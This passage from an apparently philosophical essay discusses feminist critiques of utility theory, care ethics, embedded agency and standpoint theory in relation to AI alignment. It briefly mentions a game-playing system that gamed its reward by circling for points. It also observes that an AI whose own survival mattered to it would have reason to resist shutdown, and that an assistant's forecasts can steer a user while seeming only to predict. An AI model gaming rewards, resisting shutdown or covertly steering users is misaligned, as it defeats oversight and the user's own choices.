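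Annette Baier and Eva Kittay make a related criticism of accounts of the reasoner. Nobody can rank options until other people have fed them, talked to them and taught them. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* (1999) says that in the dominant accounts of the self, "no one seems to be born and raised". Kittay adds that someone who looks after a person who can't manage alone comes to depend on others too, because the carer has less time to earn money and can't easily walk away. If Rosa stays, she will need her savings, her brothers or the state.

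In *Feminist Critiques of the Separative Model of Self*, the sociologists Paula England and Barbara Kilbourne (1990) criticize economics for assuming a "separative self", which has firm boundaries and little emotional connection to others. They connect this self with four assumptions in economics: people are selfish, nobody can compare one person's utility with another's, tastes come from outside the model and never change, and people are rational. The first three are the easiest to trace to such a self, because someone who shares other people's feelings won't be wholly selfish, can often tell who is suffering more, and will come to want different things as relationships change.

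The economist Julie Nelson argues that the same outlook determines what economists study. *Getting Past "Rational Man/Emotional Woman"* (2009) contrasts topics that orthodox economics covers, such as markets, individuals, self-interest and rationality, with topics it leaves to other fields, such as family, bodily experience, relationships and emotion. Western culture associates the first group with men. Nelson attributes the division partly to automatic habits of mind. For example, people sort words more slowly when they have to press the same key for "male" and "weak" than when they press the same key for "male" and "strong". Such habits might explain why the assumptions felt natural to economists, but they can't show that the assumptions are false, since a model that originated in prejudice could still predict well.

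Nelson doesn't want to replace the separative self with its opposite, the "soluble" self, which dissolves into others. Nelson points out that economists often use both, portraying a worker as fully independent while negotiating a contract and then, once employed, as a pair of hands that carry out the employer's decisions. Someone who described Rosa as having no interests apart from her father's would be mistaking her for a soluble self.

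### Wanting someone else's good

The axioms allow an agent to be an altruist. Some critics of rational choice theory, which uses such models to explain social behaviour, accept this. *Rational Choice and Selfishness* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, notes that the critic it answers agrees the theory makes no particular assumptions about what people prefer.

The philosopher Ann Cudd defends rational choice theory as a feminist. Driscoll and Krook (2009), in *Can There Be a Feminist Rational Choice Institutionalism?*, quote her complaint that the theory often treats men's experience as the norm, but count her among those who find it compatible with feminism. In *Oppression By Choice* (1994), she uses a rational choice model to ask how a social arrangement can oppress people who enter it through informed, voluntary choices.

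Rosa's family illustrates this kind of explanation. Suppose her brother earns 50,000 dollars a year and she earns 40,000, partly because employers pay women less. The family loses less money if she gives up work than if he does. After five years away she could earn only 30,000, so when an aunt falls ill, the family has even more reason to choose Rosa. Each decision is rational, and everyone may love her, but she ends up poorer and more dependent. The explanation requires a pay gap but doesn't require women to be natural carers.

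This shows that feminists can use the theory, but to represent care itself, a modeller has to put care into the utility function. Let R be Rosa's own welfare, F her father's, and w the weight she gives to his:

U = R + w · F

Suppose staying gives Rosa 4 and her father 8, while the job gives her 7 and him 6. Staying is then worth 4 + 8w and the job 7 + 6w, so she stays if w is greater than 1.5. At w = 1 the job is better by 13 to 12, and at w = 2 staying is better by 20 to 19.

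R and F measure how well each person's life goes, and they are not the utilities derived earlier from Rosa's answers about lotteries. The weight depends on the scale used for these measures. If the modeller doubled all of the father's numbers, the threshold would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, although nothing about Rosa had changed. So a weight of 1.5 doesn't mean that she cares 50% more about him than about herself.

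Her father presumably cares about her too. If each of them cares about the other's overall utility, and he gives hers a weight of v, then

U(Rosa) = R + w · U(father) and U(father) = F + v · U(Rosa),

which together give

U(Rosa) = (R + w · F) / (1 − wv).

While wv is below 1, this divides the value of both options by the same positive number, so the threshold stays at 1.5. But if the two care about each other so much that wv exceeds 1, as when w = 1.6 and v = 0.7, then 1 − wv is negative and the formula ranks Rosa's options backwards. A modeller can avoid the problem by having each of them care only about the other's own welfare, R or F. In that model, Rosa would have no reason to look after herself for her father's sake, although many carers do this.

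Because the theory doesn't specify what an agent wants, it also gives no agent a reason to care. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that can give water to another. Neither the agent's reward nor the workings of its world depend on which outcomes count as harm to the recipient. Swapping all the labels for good and bad outcomes therefore leaves what the agent learns unchanged, even though the recipient's thirst is among its inputs. In one test, the agent almost never poisoned the recipient, but only because it almost never gave anyone water. The paper concludes that, under its assumptions, a learner stays indifferent unless at least one signal it learns from depends on what happens to the recipient. The one-line proof doesn't rule out care arising from richer training.

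### What a weight on welfare leaves out

In a 1977 essay, Amartya Sen distinguished two reasons for helping someone. One is sympathy, when another person's suffering makes one feel worse. The other is commitment, when a person does something because they think it right, even though they believe an available alternative would leave them better off.

If Rosa stays because of sympathy, seeing her father content makes her own life better, so her well-being should perhaps be higher than 4. If she stays because of commitment, the 4 is correct and she knows it. With w set at 2, the formula predicts that she will stay in both cases. U can still summarize what she chooses, but it can't then also measure how well off she is. In the commitment case, anyone who tried to improve her life by giving her what she chooses would leave her at 4 when she could have had 7.

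The two motives can also lead to different behaviour. Suppose Rosa knew that if she moved to the new city, she would receive cheerful reports from home, whatever was really happening at home. If her concern worked only through her own feelings, she would have less reason to stay, but if she were acting from duty, she would have as much reason as before. A modeller can represent either motive by describing the outcomes in enough detail, but needs to know more about Rosa than that she stayed to tell which motive she has.

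A different problem arises if a hired carer would also bring Rosa's father's welfare to 8. Her choice is now between 4 + 8w and 7 + 8w, so the job is better by 3 whatever w is. She might still stay. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, argues that care is not interchangeable like traded goods: "We cannot outsource love or ship it across country." Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, sees the same attachment in paid work. Early in the pandemic, underpaid care workers in nursing homes often explained that they couldn't abandon a particular resident.

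The modeller can make "Rosa looks after him herself" part of the outcome and give it a value d. She then stays if d is greater than 3. A modeller who could change d from case to case could explain any behaviour, which is the familiar worry that every behaviour maximizes some utility function. The term has empirical content only if the modeller estimates d from one choice and uses it to predict another. If Rosa stays now but would leave for a job that raised her own welfare to 9, d is between 3 and 5, and a later choice could prove that estimate wrong.

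The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson builds on Sen's idea of commitment by asking who is choosing. She argues that the principles it is rational for people to act on depend on who they take themselves to be, and that people who share an identity can ask what "we" should do. Caring about each other's welfare doesn't always have the same effect as asking that question. Suppose Rosa and her brother must both be there to take their father to see a care home, but they can't reach each other to agree on a day. If both come on Saturday, when the regular staff are there, each gets 3. If both come on Sunday, each gets 2, and if they come on different days, each gets 0.

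If Rosa expects her brother on Sunday, she should come on Sunday, because 2 + 2w is more than 0 for any positive weight w on his welfare. The same is true for him, so Sunday, the worse day, remains a stable result however much they care about each other. If they instead ask what the two of them should do together, the answer is plainly Saturday. Economists such as Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden have studied this way of deciding under the name "team reasoning".

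A defender of the standard model can give Rosa a probability that her brother will come on Saturday. If that probability exceeds 40%, Saturday maximizes her expected utility. But her estimate depends on what he expects of her, and his on what she expects of him, so the model needs some other reason for either of them to favour Saturday. A shared identity could provide one. Since Rosa belongs to a family, a profession and a neighbourhood, the modeller would need independent evidence of which identity guides her choice. A modeller who picked the group after seeing her choice could explain whatever she did.

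Care also changes what people want. Gopnik writes that we love others "because we care for them", rather than the other way round. Gopnik reports that human fathers, grandparents and other carers go through physiological changes like those of biological mothers when they look after babies, and that these changes seem to influence whether they go on caring.

If so, Rosa's weight is partly a result of the decision it is supposed to settle. Suppose w is 1 today and would rise to 2 after a year of caring for her father. If she takes the job, she keeps the weight that favours the job. If she stays, she acquires the weight that favours staying. Each choice would look right to the person it produced. A modeller can include the change by making w depend on past care, and could then predict, for instance, that a daughter who covers for a sick carer for three months will be less willing to leave afterwards.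 But this requires evidence about how fast w grows. (A weight that grew because everyone expects daughters to stay raises a further problem, about preferences that form under narrow options.)

The difficulty is greater with an infant, who has hardly any settled preferences to promote. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* (2023), Gopnik observes that caregivers raise children who can come to reject the values they were taught, and that this has let human goals change from one generation to the next.

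### Modelling care

Gopnik blames utility theory for part of the scientific neglect of care. In a 2025 interview with Early Childhood Matters, Gopnik says the theory treats people as agents who pursue their own goals, or who negotiate so that both sides can achieve theirs. Care, by contrast, demands nothing in return, and it is asymmetrical because the carer has abilities or resources that the other person lacks. Gopnik also denies that caring just means adding someone's goals to one's own utilities, since a carer sees that the two sets of goals differ and may conflict. The weighted formula handles that point better than Gopnik suggests, because R and F remain separate terms, but it doesn't specify what F should measure.

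Rosa's father may want to keep driving although it is no longer safe. In *The cognitive science of caregiving* (a summary of a 2025 symposium), Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues distinguish three aims a carer might have: the other person's good as an observer would judge it, their good as they see it, and their ability to pursue their own goals. If Rosa has the first aim, she takes the car keys. If she has the second, she might leave them with him. If she has the third, she might sign him up for a taxi service he can call himself.

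Max Kleiman-Weiner's contribution to the symposium models the third aim mathematically. In existing models of helping, the helper maximizes the other person's immediate utility, which can leave that person unable to cope alone. Kleiman-Weiner divides time into a period when the carer and learner are together and a later one when the learner must act alone. The carer chooses the actions that maximize the learner's expected utility in the later period.

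Suppose tying a child's shoes is worth 5 to the child now and 2 later, while letting the child struggle is worth 1 now and 9 later. The ordinary helper ties the shoes, but Kleiman-Weiner's carer lets the child struggle. The model also allows a carer to let a child take manageable risks. Finding the best strategy is usually intractable, so Kleiman-Weiner looks to machine learning for approximations.

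The carer in this model still maximizes expected utility, so the mathematics can represent at least one kind of care. The model fits children better than Rosa's father, who will not become independent. A carer who valued only future independence would have no reason to comfort a dying man. A modeller could add his present comfort to the utility function, but would then have to decide how much weight to give it relative to his remaining independence.

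Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard used a related model to study why parents step in too often. In the model, parents weigh how able they think the child is against the drawbacks and benefits of letting the child try. In data from more than 400 American parents of preschool children, both factors predicted when a parent took over. The parents often misjudged the child's ability, or how much the child would gain from trying. Love for the child, represented as a large weight on the child's welfare, wouldn't correct either mistake.

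Alignment research has moved towards similar problems from another direction. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes how each new training method has changed the relation between a person and a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes a reward function and the system maximizes it, like a subordinate working for a bonus. In 2016 a system playing a boat-racing game learned to score points by circling endlessly in a harbour. Parents who use incentives have the same trouble. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, until he found her force-feeding the boy water. But Christian notes that in a family the carer sets the rewards, and only as a short-term tactic.

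In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone act, infers their goal and adopts it. Children do something similar by eighteen months, when they will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. Training from human feedback is less tied to the individual, since it yields the answer that a panel of raters would most approve of. Christian sees adopting another's goals as an important part of care, but not the whole. A frail person may be unable to demonstrate what they want. Carers also give help nobody asked for and sometimes refuse requests. A system that adopted the goals implied by a compulsive gambler's behaviour would help them gamble.

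Christian says a carer might refuse someone because of the carer's own wishes, what the person will later be glad of, the person's higher goals, or what is good for the person whatever they want. Alignment resembles care less than it seems to, because a good valet also adopts his employer's goals but may not care about him at all.

### Doubts about care ethics

Many of these criticisms draw on the ethics of care, which gives the motive of care a central place in morality. Its best-known source is the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who reported in 1982 that women tended to reason about moral problems in terms of particular people and relationships, and men in terms of rules and justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology*, critics replied that the samples were inadequate, that education explained the differences better than gender did, and that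 the claim revived old stereotypes. The dispute over whether men and women differ morally is much older. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft denied that there were separate virtues for each sex, according to the encyclopedia's *Feminist Ethics*, and a century later Anna Julia Cooper wanted boys to learn tenderness and girls self-reliance. The criticism of the idealized agent doesn't depend on Gilligan's findings, because men and women alike need care as infants, and many need it again at the end of their lives.

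Partiality is a harder problem. Gopnik concedes that intense devotion to one's own family can turn into indifference or hostility towards outsiders. In the formula, Rosa might give her father a weight of 2 and the man next door a weight of 0. Caring more deeply for her father won't help her work out what she owes the neighbour. Hospitals and welfare offices also need rules for people whom nobody there loves.

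Other feminists fear that praising care helps people exploit carers. Claudia Card argues that women's caring is often a way to survive under men who have power over them, and Sarah Hoagland objects to basing an ethic on a mother's unreciprocated care for her child. Such exploitation could affect many people. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Care as a Distinct Intelligence* (2026) reports that one in four Americans are now caregivers, 50% more than in 2015.

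Jean Hampton even recommended self-interest. She thought that Amy, a girl in Gilligan's work who always puts other people's needs first, bordered on servility. Hampton preferred a morality based on the bargains that self-interested people would accept, with the added assumption that everyone has intrinsic worth, so that people with little to offer still count. This gives the weighted formula an unexpected merit, because it shows that Rosa loses 3 and her father gains 2 if she stays, whereas an ethic that only praised her devotion might leave out her loss. But the formula doesn't limit how much Rosa sacrifices. At w = 100, she would give up almost anything for a slight improvement in her father's week.

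### What the axioms require

England and Kilbourne (1990), in *Does Rational Choice Theory Assume a Separative Self?*, note that two critics of their article, Debra Friedman and Carol Diem, agreed that all four assumptions listed in the article should be questioned in a good theory. Only one of the four, rationality, is part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Modellers add selfishness. The theorem doesn't prove that people's utilities can't be compared. It applies to preferences at a single time and doesn't cover where they came from or whether they will change. Assistance games add the assumption that θ is fixed. The axioms also don't require the agent to be a single person, so Rosa and her brother could satisfy them as a pair.

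So most of the feminist criticism applies to how economists and AI researchers use the model. But the axioms themselves also restrict what a caring person can prefer. Completeness rules out Rosa's preferential gap, and continuity rules out refusing to accept any risk to her father, however small.

Independence causes more trouble. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Under independence, a toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either of them, so her preference for the toss violates the axiom. The usual repair is to count "her daughter gets it after a fair toss" and "her daughter gets it because her mother chose her" as different outcomes. But the theorem requires preferences over every lottery on these outcomes, including one that yields "her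 daughter gets it after a fair toss" for certain, without a toss. The mother must then have preferences about an impossible option, and no choice she could face would reveal them.

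## Can a reasoner stand outside its own situation?

The idealized agent is detached in two ways. In much of alignment theory, it reasons from outside the physical world, as a player does from outside a video game. It also usually has no history or social position that could affect its judgement. Alignment theorists have criticized the first kind of detachment, and feminist philosophers the second. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere" could describe either kind, but in different senses.

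### An agent outside its world

The purest example of physical detachment is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. It doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight

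2^(−ℓ(q)),

which favours simple explanations. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit its history so far, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest.

Suppose only two programs still fit, one 10 bits long and the other 13, and AIXI has one action left. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 8/9. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and the longer one gives 1 for pressing the right, AIXI's expected reward is 0.89 for the left button and 0.11 for the right, so it presses the left.

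Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI learns from its environment but assumes that nothing there can alter its decision procedure.

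Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast this kind of agent with one that is part of the world it acts on. An embedded agent has no fixed input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, is made of the same sort of parts, and can reason about itself and change itself. Rosa's assistant is an embedded agent because it runs on servers that people can switch off, its advice changes the family it is trying to model, and it couldn't store a complete description of even one household. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that real agents depend on their environment for resources, and that the environment can spy on, manipulate and damage them. Kittay's carers depend on others in much the same way.

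Bayesian learners reliably end up with good predictions if the true world is among the hypotheses they consider. An agent too small to hold one full description of the world can't count on this guarantee. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proves that an embedded agent's capacity can't exceed the number of its internal states. An agent with ten bits of memory, for example, has 1,024 states, so it can tell apart at most 1,024 different pasts.

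Reasoning about oneself causes a stranger problem. Suppose an agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and wants only money. If it already knows that it will take the 10, the probability that it takes the 5 is zero, so working out what it would get by taking the 5 means dividing zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that takes $5 when it could take $10. Slightly simplified, it searches for a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If a proof exists, the program will find it, given enough time, and take the $5, which makes the first half of the sentence true. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the program can prove this. By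 a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove that a sentence is true if provable can also prove the sentence itself. The program therefore finds its proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they rigged the example slightly by making the $10 the default, but the general danger remains that an agent can wrongly judge an option to be bad, avoid it, and so never discover the mistake.

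### Putting the agent into its own model

An obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else it observes. Wyeth and Hutter found that this version can fail at a trivial task. When each reward copies the agent's last action, there are some sequences of actions for which it never reliably learns the pattern. But those sequences come from an imagined adversary, and the agent's own policy might never produce them. A small change to how the agent calculates probabilities also lets it learn any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. This lets an agent reason about others like itself without an endless regress.

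Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on that device. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain the agents themselves, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Take a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If an agent thinks its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability q, then

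cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Classical game theory treats the copy's choice as independent, in which case defecting always scores 1 or 2 points more. Decision theorists have long disputed whether a rational agent may count its own choice as evidence about the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues side with those who say it may. They argue that a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a reasoner that favours short programs will expect to find others like itself.

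These agents still maximize expected reward. Expected utility theory therefore doesn't need AIXI's fixed boundary, although anyone who removes it must redefine an action's expected utility. The recent work also solves the problem of self-reference much better than the problem of size. Wyeth and Hutter call the unlimited computing power of the agent with a reflective oracle a serious limitation, and the ideal agents of Meulemans and colleagues also use a reflective oracle. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) is similarly idealized. It proves that someone could build an agent that can rewrite itself in any way at any time but will choose not to.

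A reasoner inside the world can also change it just by making a prediction. Suppose Rosa's assistant tells her there is a 90% chance that she will stay with her father. She treats the matter as settled, and the chance is 90%. Had the assistant said 10%, she would have started packing, and the chance would have been 10%. Either forecast is accurate once made. Economists proved in 1954 that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one such forecast exists, but their proof doesn't help an assistant choose when there are two. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes giving a set of estimates instead. When the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the set shrinks to a single number. For Rosa, a set would at least show that the outcome depends partly on what she hears. If the assistant gave her only one number, it would influence her decision while appearing only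 to predict it.

### Knowing from a social position

The second criticism concerns a reasoner's place in society. In 1988 Donna Haraway, a historian and philosopher of science, attacked what she called the "God trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. She argued that all knowledge is situated: people know things through particular bodies, tools and positions. She didn't conclude that every claim is as good as any other. *Situated Bayes* (Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller, 2025) describes her view as recasting objectivity as "positioned rationality", in which people can locate whoever makes a claim and hold them to account for it.

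The philosopher Sandra Harding called for "strong objectivity". Ordinary standards require scientists to keep their values out of their results, but doing so doesn't expose assumptions they all share. Harding wanted researchers to examine their own starting points as critically as their data, and to begin from the lives of people left out of the dominant view.

Both ideas feed into standpoint theory. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, set out three claims that its supporters share:

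- Situated knowledge: what someone is in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
- Achievement: a standpoint is a set of concepts, skills and habits of attention that people develop together by reflecting on oppression and resisting it. Nobody has one just by belonging to a group, and outsiders can acquire one by taking part in that work.
- Epistemic advantage: the standpoints of marginalized groups can give those who hold them better knowledge of some subjects.

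In a care home, the manager knows the budget and the regulations, while a night carer knows which residents lie awake and afraid and which colleagues ignore the alarm. This difference illustrates the first claim. If the carers have also compared notes for years, campaigned for better staffing, and traced individual lapses to how the home sets its rotas, they may have a standpoint in the second claim's sense. The third claim is that they will then understand neglect, though not necessarily the budget, better than the manager does.

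Feminist and anthropological critics raised similar issues with much earlier AI. Cyc, a project that began in 1984, tried to give a computer common sense by having people write down an enormous number of everyday facts, so what counted as common sense depended on who wrote them down. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman et al., 2026) cites Alison Adam's criticism from 2000 that systems like Cyc imposed one view of the world and presented it as objective.

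The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a different objection in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), after studying people struggling with a photocopier that had a computerized help system. The system assumed that users were following a plan and inferred their place in it from events such as a pressed button or an opened lid. It couldn't detect anything else, so when someone pressed the right button for the wrong reason, it continued as if nothing was wrong. Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources when responding to circumstances, but that plans don't determine what people do. The AI in an assistance game is far more flexible, but it also infers goals from a thin record of behaviour and can misread people for the same reason.

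### Why the two criticisms are independent

A theorist can accept that every reasoner is a small physical thing and still deny that social position matters. On this view, the manager and the night carer have limited brains but would agree if they shared all their evidence and reasoned carefully. The mathematics of embedded agents contains nothing about class or gender.

Someone could equally accept that knowledge is socially situated and keep AIXI's boundary. Suppose a reasoner has unlimited memory and nothing in the world can damage or rewrite it, but it sees the world only through a screen showing newspapers owned by a few rich families. It would still know little about night shifts. Even AIXI has a kind of starting point, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Whoever chooses the language therefore affects which explanations count as simple for AIXI.

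The remedies are also separate. A developer wouldn't solve the puzzle of the two banknotes by consulting night carers, or be led to consult them by solving it.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) tries to connect an agent's physical situation with concern for others. It proposes building conditions such as mortality into reinforcement learning, arguing that robust alignment might emerge only in a system whose own condition matters to it. But being able to die gives a creature a reason to look after itself, not necessarily anyone else. In the simulation where one agent could give another water, it stayed indifferent unless something in its training depended on the recipient. An AI whose own survival mattered to it would also have a new reason to resist shutdown.

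### Prior beliefs as a record of position

Bayesian statistics offers one way to put social position into mathematics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a set of probabilities that represents what they believe before seeing the data, and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) · P(θ).

Here θ is the unknown quantity, P(θ) is the prior, and P(data | θ), the likelihood, is the probability of the data given each value of θ. Schindler and colleagues suggest that a prior can partly represent the position of the person who holds it. Statisticians already have methods for turning experts' knowledge into priors, and Schindler and colleagues would extend the word "expert" to people whose experience gives them privileged knowledge of an issue.

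Suppose θ is the share of night alarms in the care home that staff answer promptly. The manager's prior is as strong as if they had seen 8 prompt answers out of 10, and the night carer's as if they had seen 2 out of 10. An inspector then checks the alarm log and finds that staff answered 60% of calls promptly:

| Calls in the log | Manager's estimate | Carer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
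| 10 | 70% | 40% |
| 100 | 62% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% |

Their positions matter a great deal with ten calls but hardly at all with a thousand. This is the standard reply to worries about subjective priors, and it suggests that situated knowledge matters mainly when evidence is scarce.

But the carer may know that staff often cancel an alarm from the desk without going to the resident. In that case the log doesn't measure how often residents get help, and a thousand entries will make both people confident of the wrong figure. To use what the carer knows, the inspector has to change the likelihood, the part of the model that describes how the records are produced. Standpoint theorists say that position affects how people interpret evidence as well as what they believe beforehand, so a prior can capture only part of the effect these theorists describe.

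Schindler and colleagues acknowledge limits in their own work. They say that some things don't translate into numbers, and that treating a prior as a fixed statement of someone's identity just moves the difficulty elsewhere. They also point out that machine learning developers usually choose supposedly neutral priors.

Schindler and colleagues' own demonstration gives a reason to be wary of such neutrality. They took the ten most common words in a journal issue and used each word's total count to predict how many articles it appeared in. An ordinary regression produced a single line with a slope of 0.016. The Bayesian version produced a wide spread of possible lines, with an average slope of 0.030. They stress that the spread undermines the authority of the single line. The change in slope seems more informative. They knew only that the line's starting height had to be positive, but they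 chose a conventional prior that also made any height above 3 very unlikely. The ordinary regression had put the height at 4.2. That choice of prior, which didn't draw on anyone's social position, probably explains most of the difference in slope.

### When annotators disagree

Training data for AI raises the same issue on a large scale. Suppose ten people label an online post, and two of them recognize a coded insult that the other eight miss. A majority vote records the post as harmless. An average records 20% hostility, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. Either way, the developer can't tell that the two had noticed something. Smart and colleagues found that papers on value alignment rarely specify whose values they address, so readers often can't tell who was likely to be outvoted.

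Fazelpour and Fleisher call this loss "perspectival homogenization". Many AI researchers already accept that disagreement matters for questions of taste or politics. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that it also matters when there is a right answer, as when doctors label medical records or testers look for security flaws. People from different backgrounds notice different things. Someone who expects to face disagreement prepares better and gives more reasons. Disagreement from other informed people is also evidence that one may be wrong, so a developer who discards the dissent will be too confident in the data.

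Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore want annotators to explain their judgements and, where possible, to see one another's reasons. Suppose one tester knows of a second database that would let an attacker identify people from an AI's apparently harmless answer. The tester's vote alone would look eccentric, but the explanation would persuade the other testers. Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think every minority view should be preserved, because giving dissenters equal space where there is a justified consensus would misrepresent the state of knowledge. Since discussion takes time and causes friction, they suggest limiting it to where it helps most.

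They also warn developers against treating demographic groups as standpoints. Adding more annotators from a marginalized group may achieve little if they have never had the chance to think the issue through with others, and it can leave the developer falsely confident that everyone has had a say.

Arzberger and colleagues tested a method for finding out what influences individual judgements. They asked 30 crowd workers, aged 19 to 67, to list their ethnicity, gender and ability and describe how these had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. They highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained why. The task took 32 minutes on average, and five of the workers later gave interviews.

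The same person often drew on different parts of their identity for the two texts. One Black woman referred to her gender when she criticized the job advertisement and to her ethnicity when she criticized the beauty product, which she thought presented darker skin as inferior. Another Black woman said that the beauty advertisement made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Recording only ethnicity and gender would have made the two women seem interchangeable. One worker first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that requiring native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. Some workers said they couldn't judge certain kinds of disadvantage.

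The exercise had drawbacks. One interviewee found it emotional to recall childhood experiences, and another felt guilty about being privileged. Some workers gave up on explaining, and one wrote only "Women". The tags were also unreliable. One worker wrote mainly about people on low incomes but tagged the passage with gender.

This is good evidence that crowd workers can supply reasons that demographic data would miss, but weaker evidence that social position caused their judgements. The task asked how identity had shaped their views, so it isn't surprising that they answered in those terms, and no comparison group rated the texts without reflecting. Arzberger and colleagues also wrote the texts to contain obvious cues about fairness, and didn't train a model on the results. They suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

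### Why should one standpoint be better?

The philosopher Louise Antony identified a difficulty for this approach, known as the bias paradox. Feminist critics fault much of science and philosophy for reflecting men's point of view. But if all knowledge reflects some point of view, reflecting one can't be a fault. The critics must either admit that impartiality is possible or find another reason to prefer one partial view to another.

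Antony chose the second course. She argued that bias as such isn't bad, because nobody could learn anything without some. AIXI, for instance, could learn nothing if it didn't favour short programs, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine can't infer what people want without assumptions about them. Some biases lead towards the truth and others away from it, and people can investigate which are which. On this view, male bias in science is bad because it produced false theories.

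This works well for the night carer. If she predicts the results of unannounced inspections better than the manager does, she has earned trust on that subject, and others can recognize this without standing outside their own situations. It also makes the claim of epistemic advantage modest and testable, since she might turn out to be wrong. Fazelpour and Fleisher endorse standpoint theory, but they observe that feminist empiricism, the weaker view that people in different positions have different evidence, would support much the same conclusions about disagreement.

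The second claim, that a standpoint is an achievement, is harder to test because someone has to decide who has achieved one. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups. Such people often know a great deal, but they have their own interests, and members of the group may disagree with them. A standpoint theorist could say, perhaps correctly, that the woman who liked the beauty advertisement hasn't yet reflected on it with others. But if theorists discount every member of a group who disagrees with their theory, no member can ever show that it is mistaken.

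Questions of value are harder still, because no inspection can settle them. The carers know more than the manager about what it is like to restrain a frightened man who keeps trying to stand, or to let him risk a fall, but that doesn't settle how much safety is worth. (Some theorists would ask what people would conclude after ideal reflection, an idea that comes up later.) Philosophers such as Helen Longino locate objectivity in a community's procedures instead of in any individual. On this view, a judgement deserves trust when it has survived criticism from people with different assumptions who all had a real chance to be heard. This avoids ranking standpoints in advance, but it depends on the impartial rule that the force of a criticism shouldn't depend on the rank of the person who makes it.

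### Impartiality as protection for the weak

That rule matters most to people without power. Rosa's father can't argue his case and has nothing to offer the staff in return for their attention. If they favoured the residents they liked, or those whose families complained loudest, he would do badly. He needs an inspector who ignores all this. Groups that have suffered discrimination have often demanded this kind of impartiality from courts and employers.

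Anyone, including the powerful, can also appeal to personal experience. Schindler and colleagues, who are sympathetic to situated knowledge, complain that reactionary movements now use "lived experience" to justify resentment. A developer who gave extra weight to anyone claiming a special standpoint would need some way to guard against this misuse.

The best reply is that critics of the God trick can still accept impartiality towards people. An inspector can give every resident's suffering the same weight while admitting that it is hard to see from an office. To treat the residents equally, the inspector has to learn from the carers that the alarm log is misleading. Harding's strong objectivity fits this well, because it requires more scrutiny of assumptions.

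Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) draw a related distinction in *Abstracted Away*. They accept that all computing leaves out detail, but they object to "ungrounded" abstraction, which removes details that matter for the purpose at hand. Their example is an assignment in a data science course that told students to predict insurance risk from medical records and to delete people whose values were far from the norm. All three authors belonged to groups that the deletion removed. The assignment asked students to discuss who was missing, but nothing they said could change the method or the marks.

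This is a personal account of one course, so it can't show how common the practice is. Deleting outliers is sometimes right, for instance when a typing error gives a patient a height of 17 metres. But if the unusual values belong to real people with unusual bodies, a model trained without them will probably serve them worst. An ordinary impartial test could have revealed the problem by including the people the assignment had removed and measuring the model's errors separately for each group. The students' position helped them see that someone should run that test.

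## When is a preference a person's own?

A person's social position can affect what they want as well as what they know. Suppose the good care home gives its last place to someone else, and Rosa's brothers say they can't help with their father. A week later Rosa asks her assistant to turn down the job offer, saying she never really wanted the job, though she had wanted it for years. She may have reconsidered, or she may have stopped wanting the job because she could no longer see a way to take it. In the second case, philosophers would say she has an adaptive preference, meaning one shaped by narrow or oppressive options.

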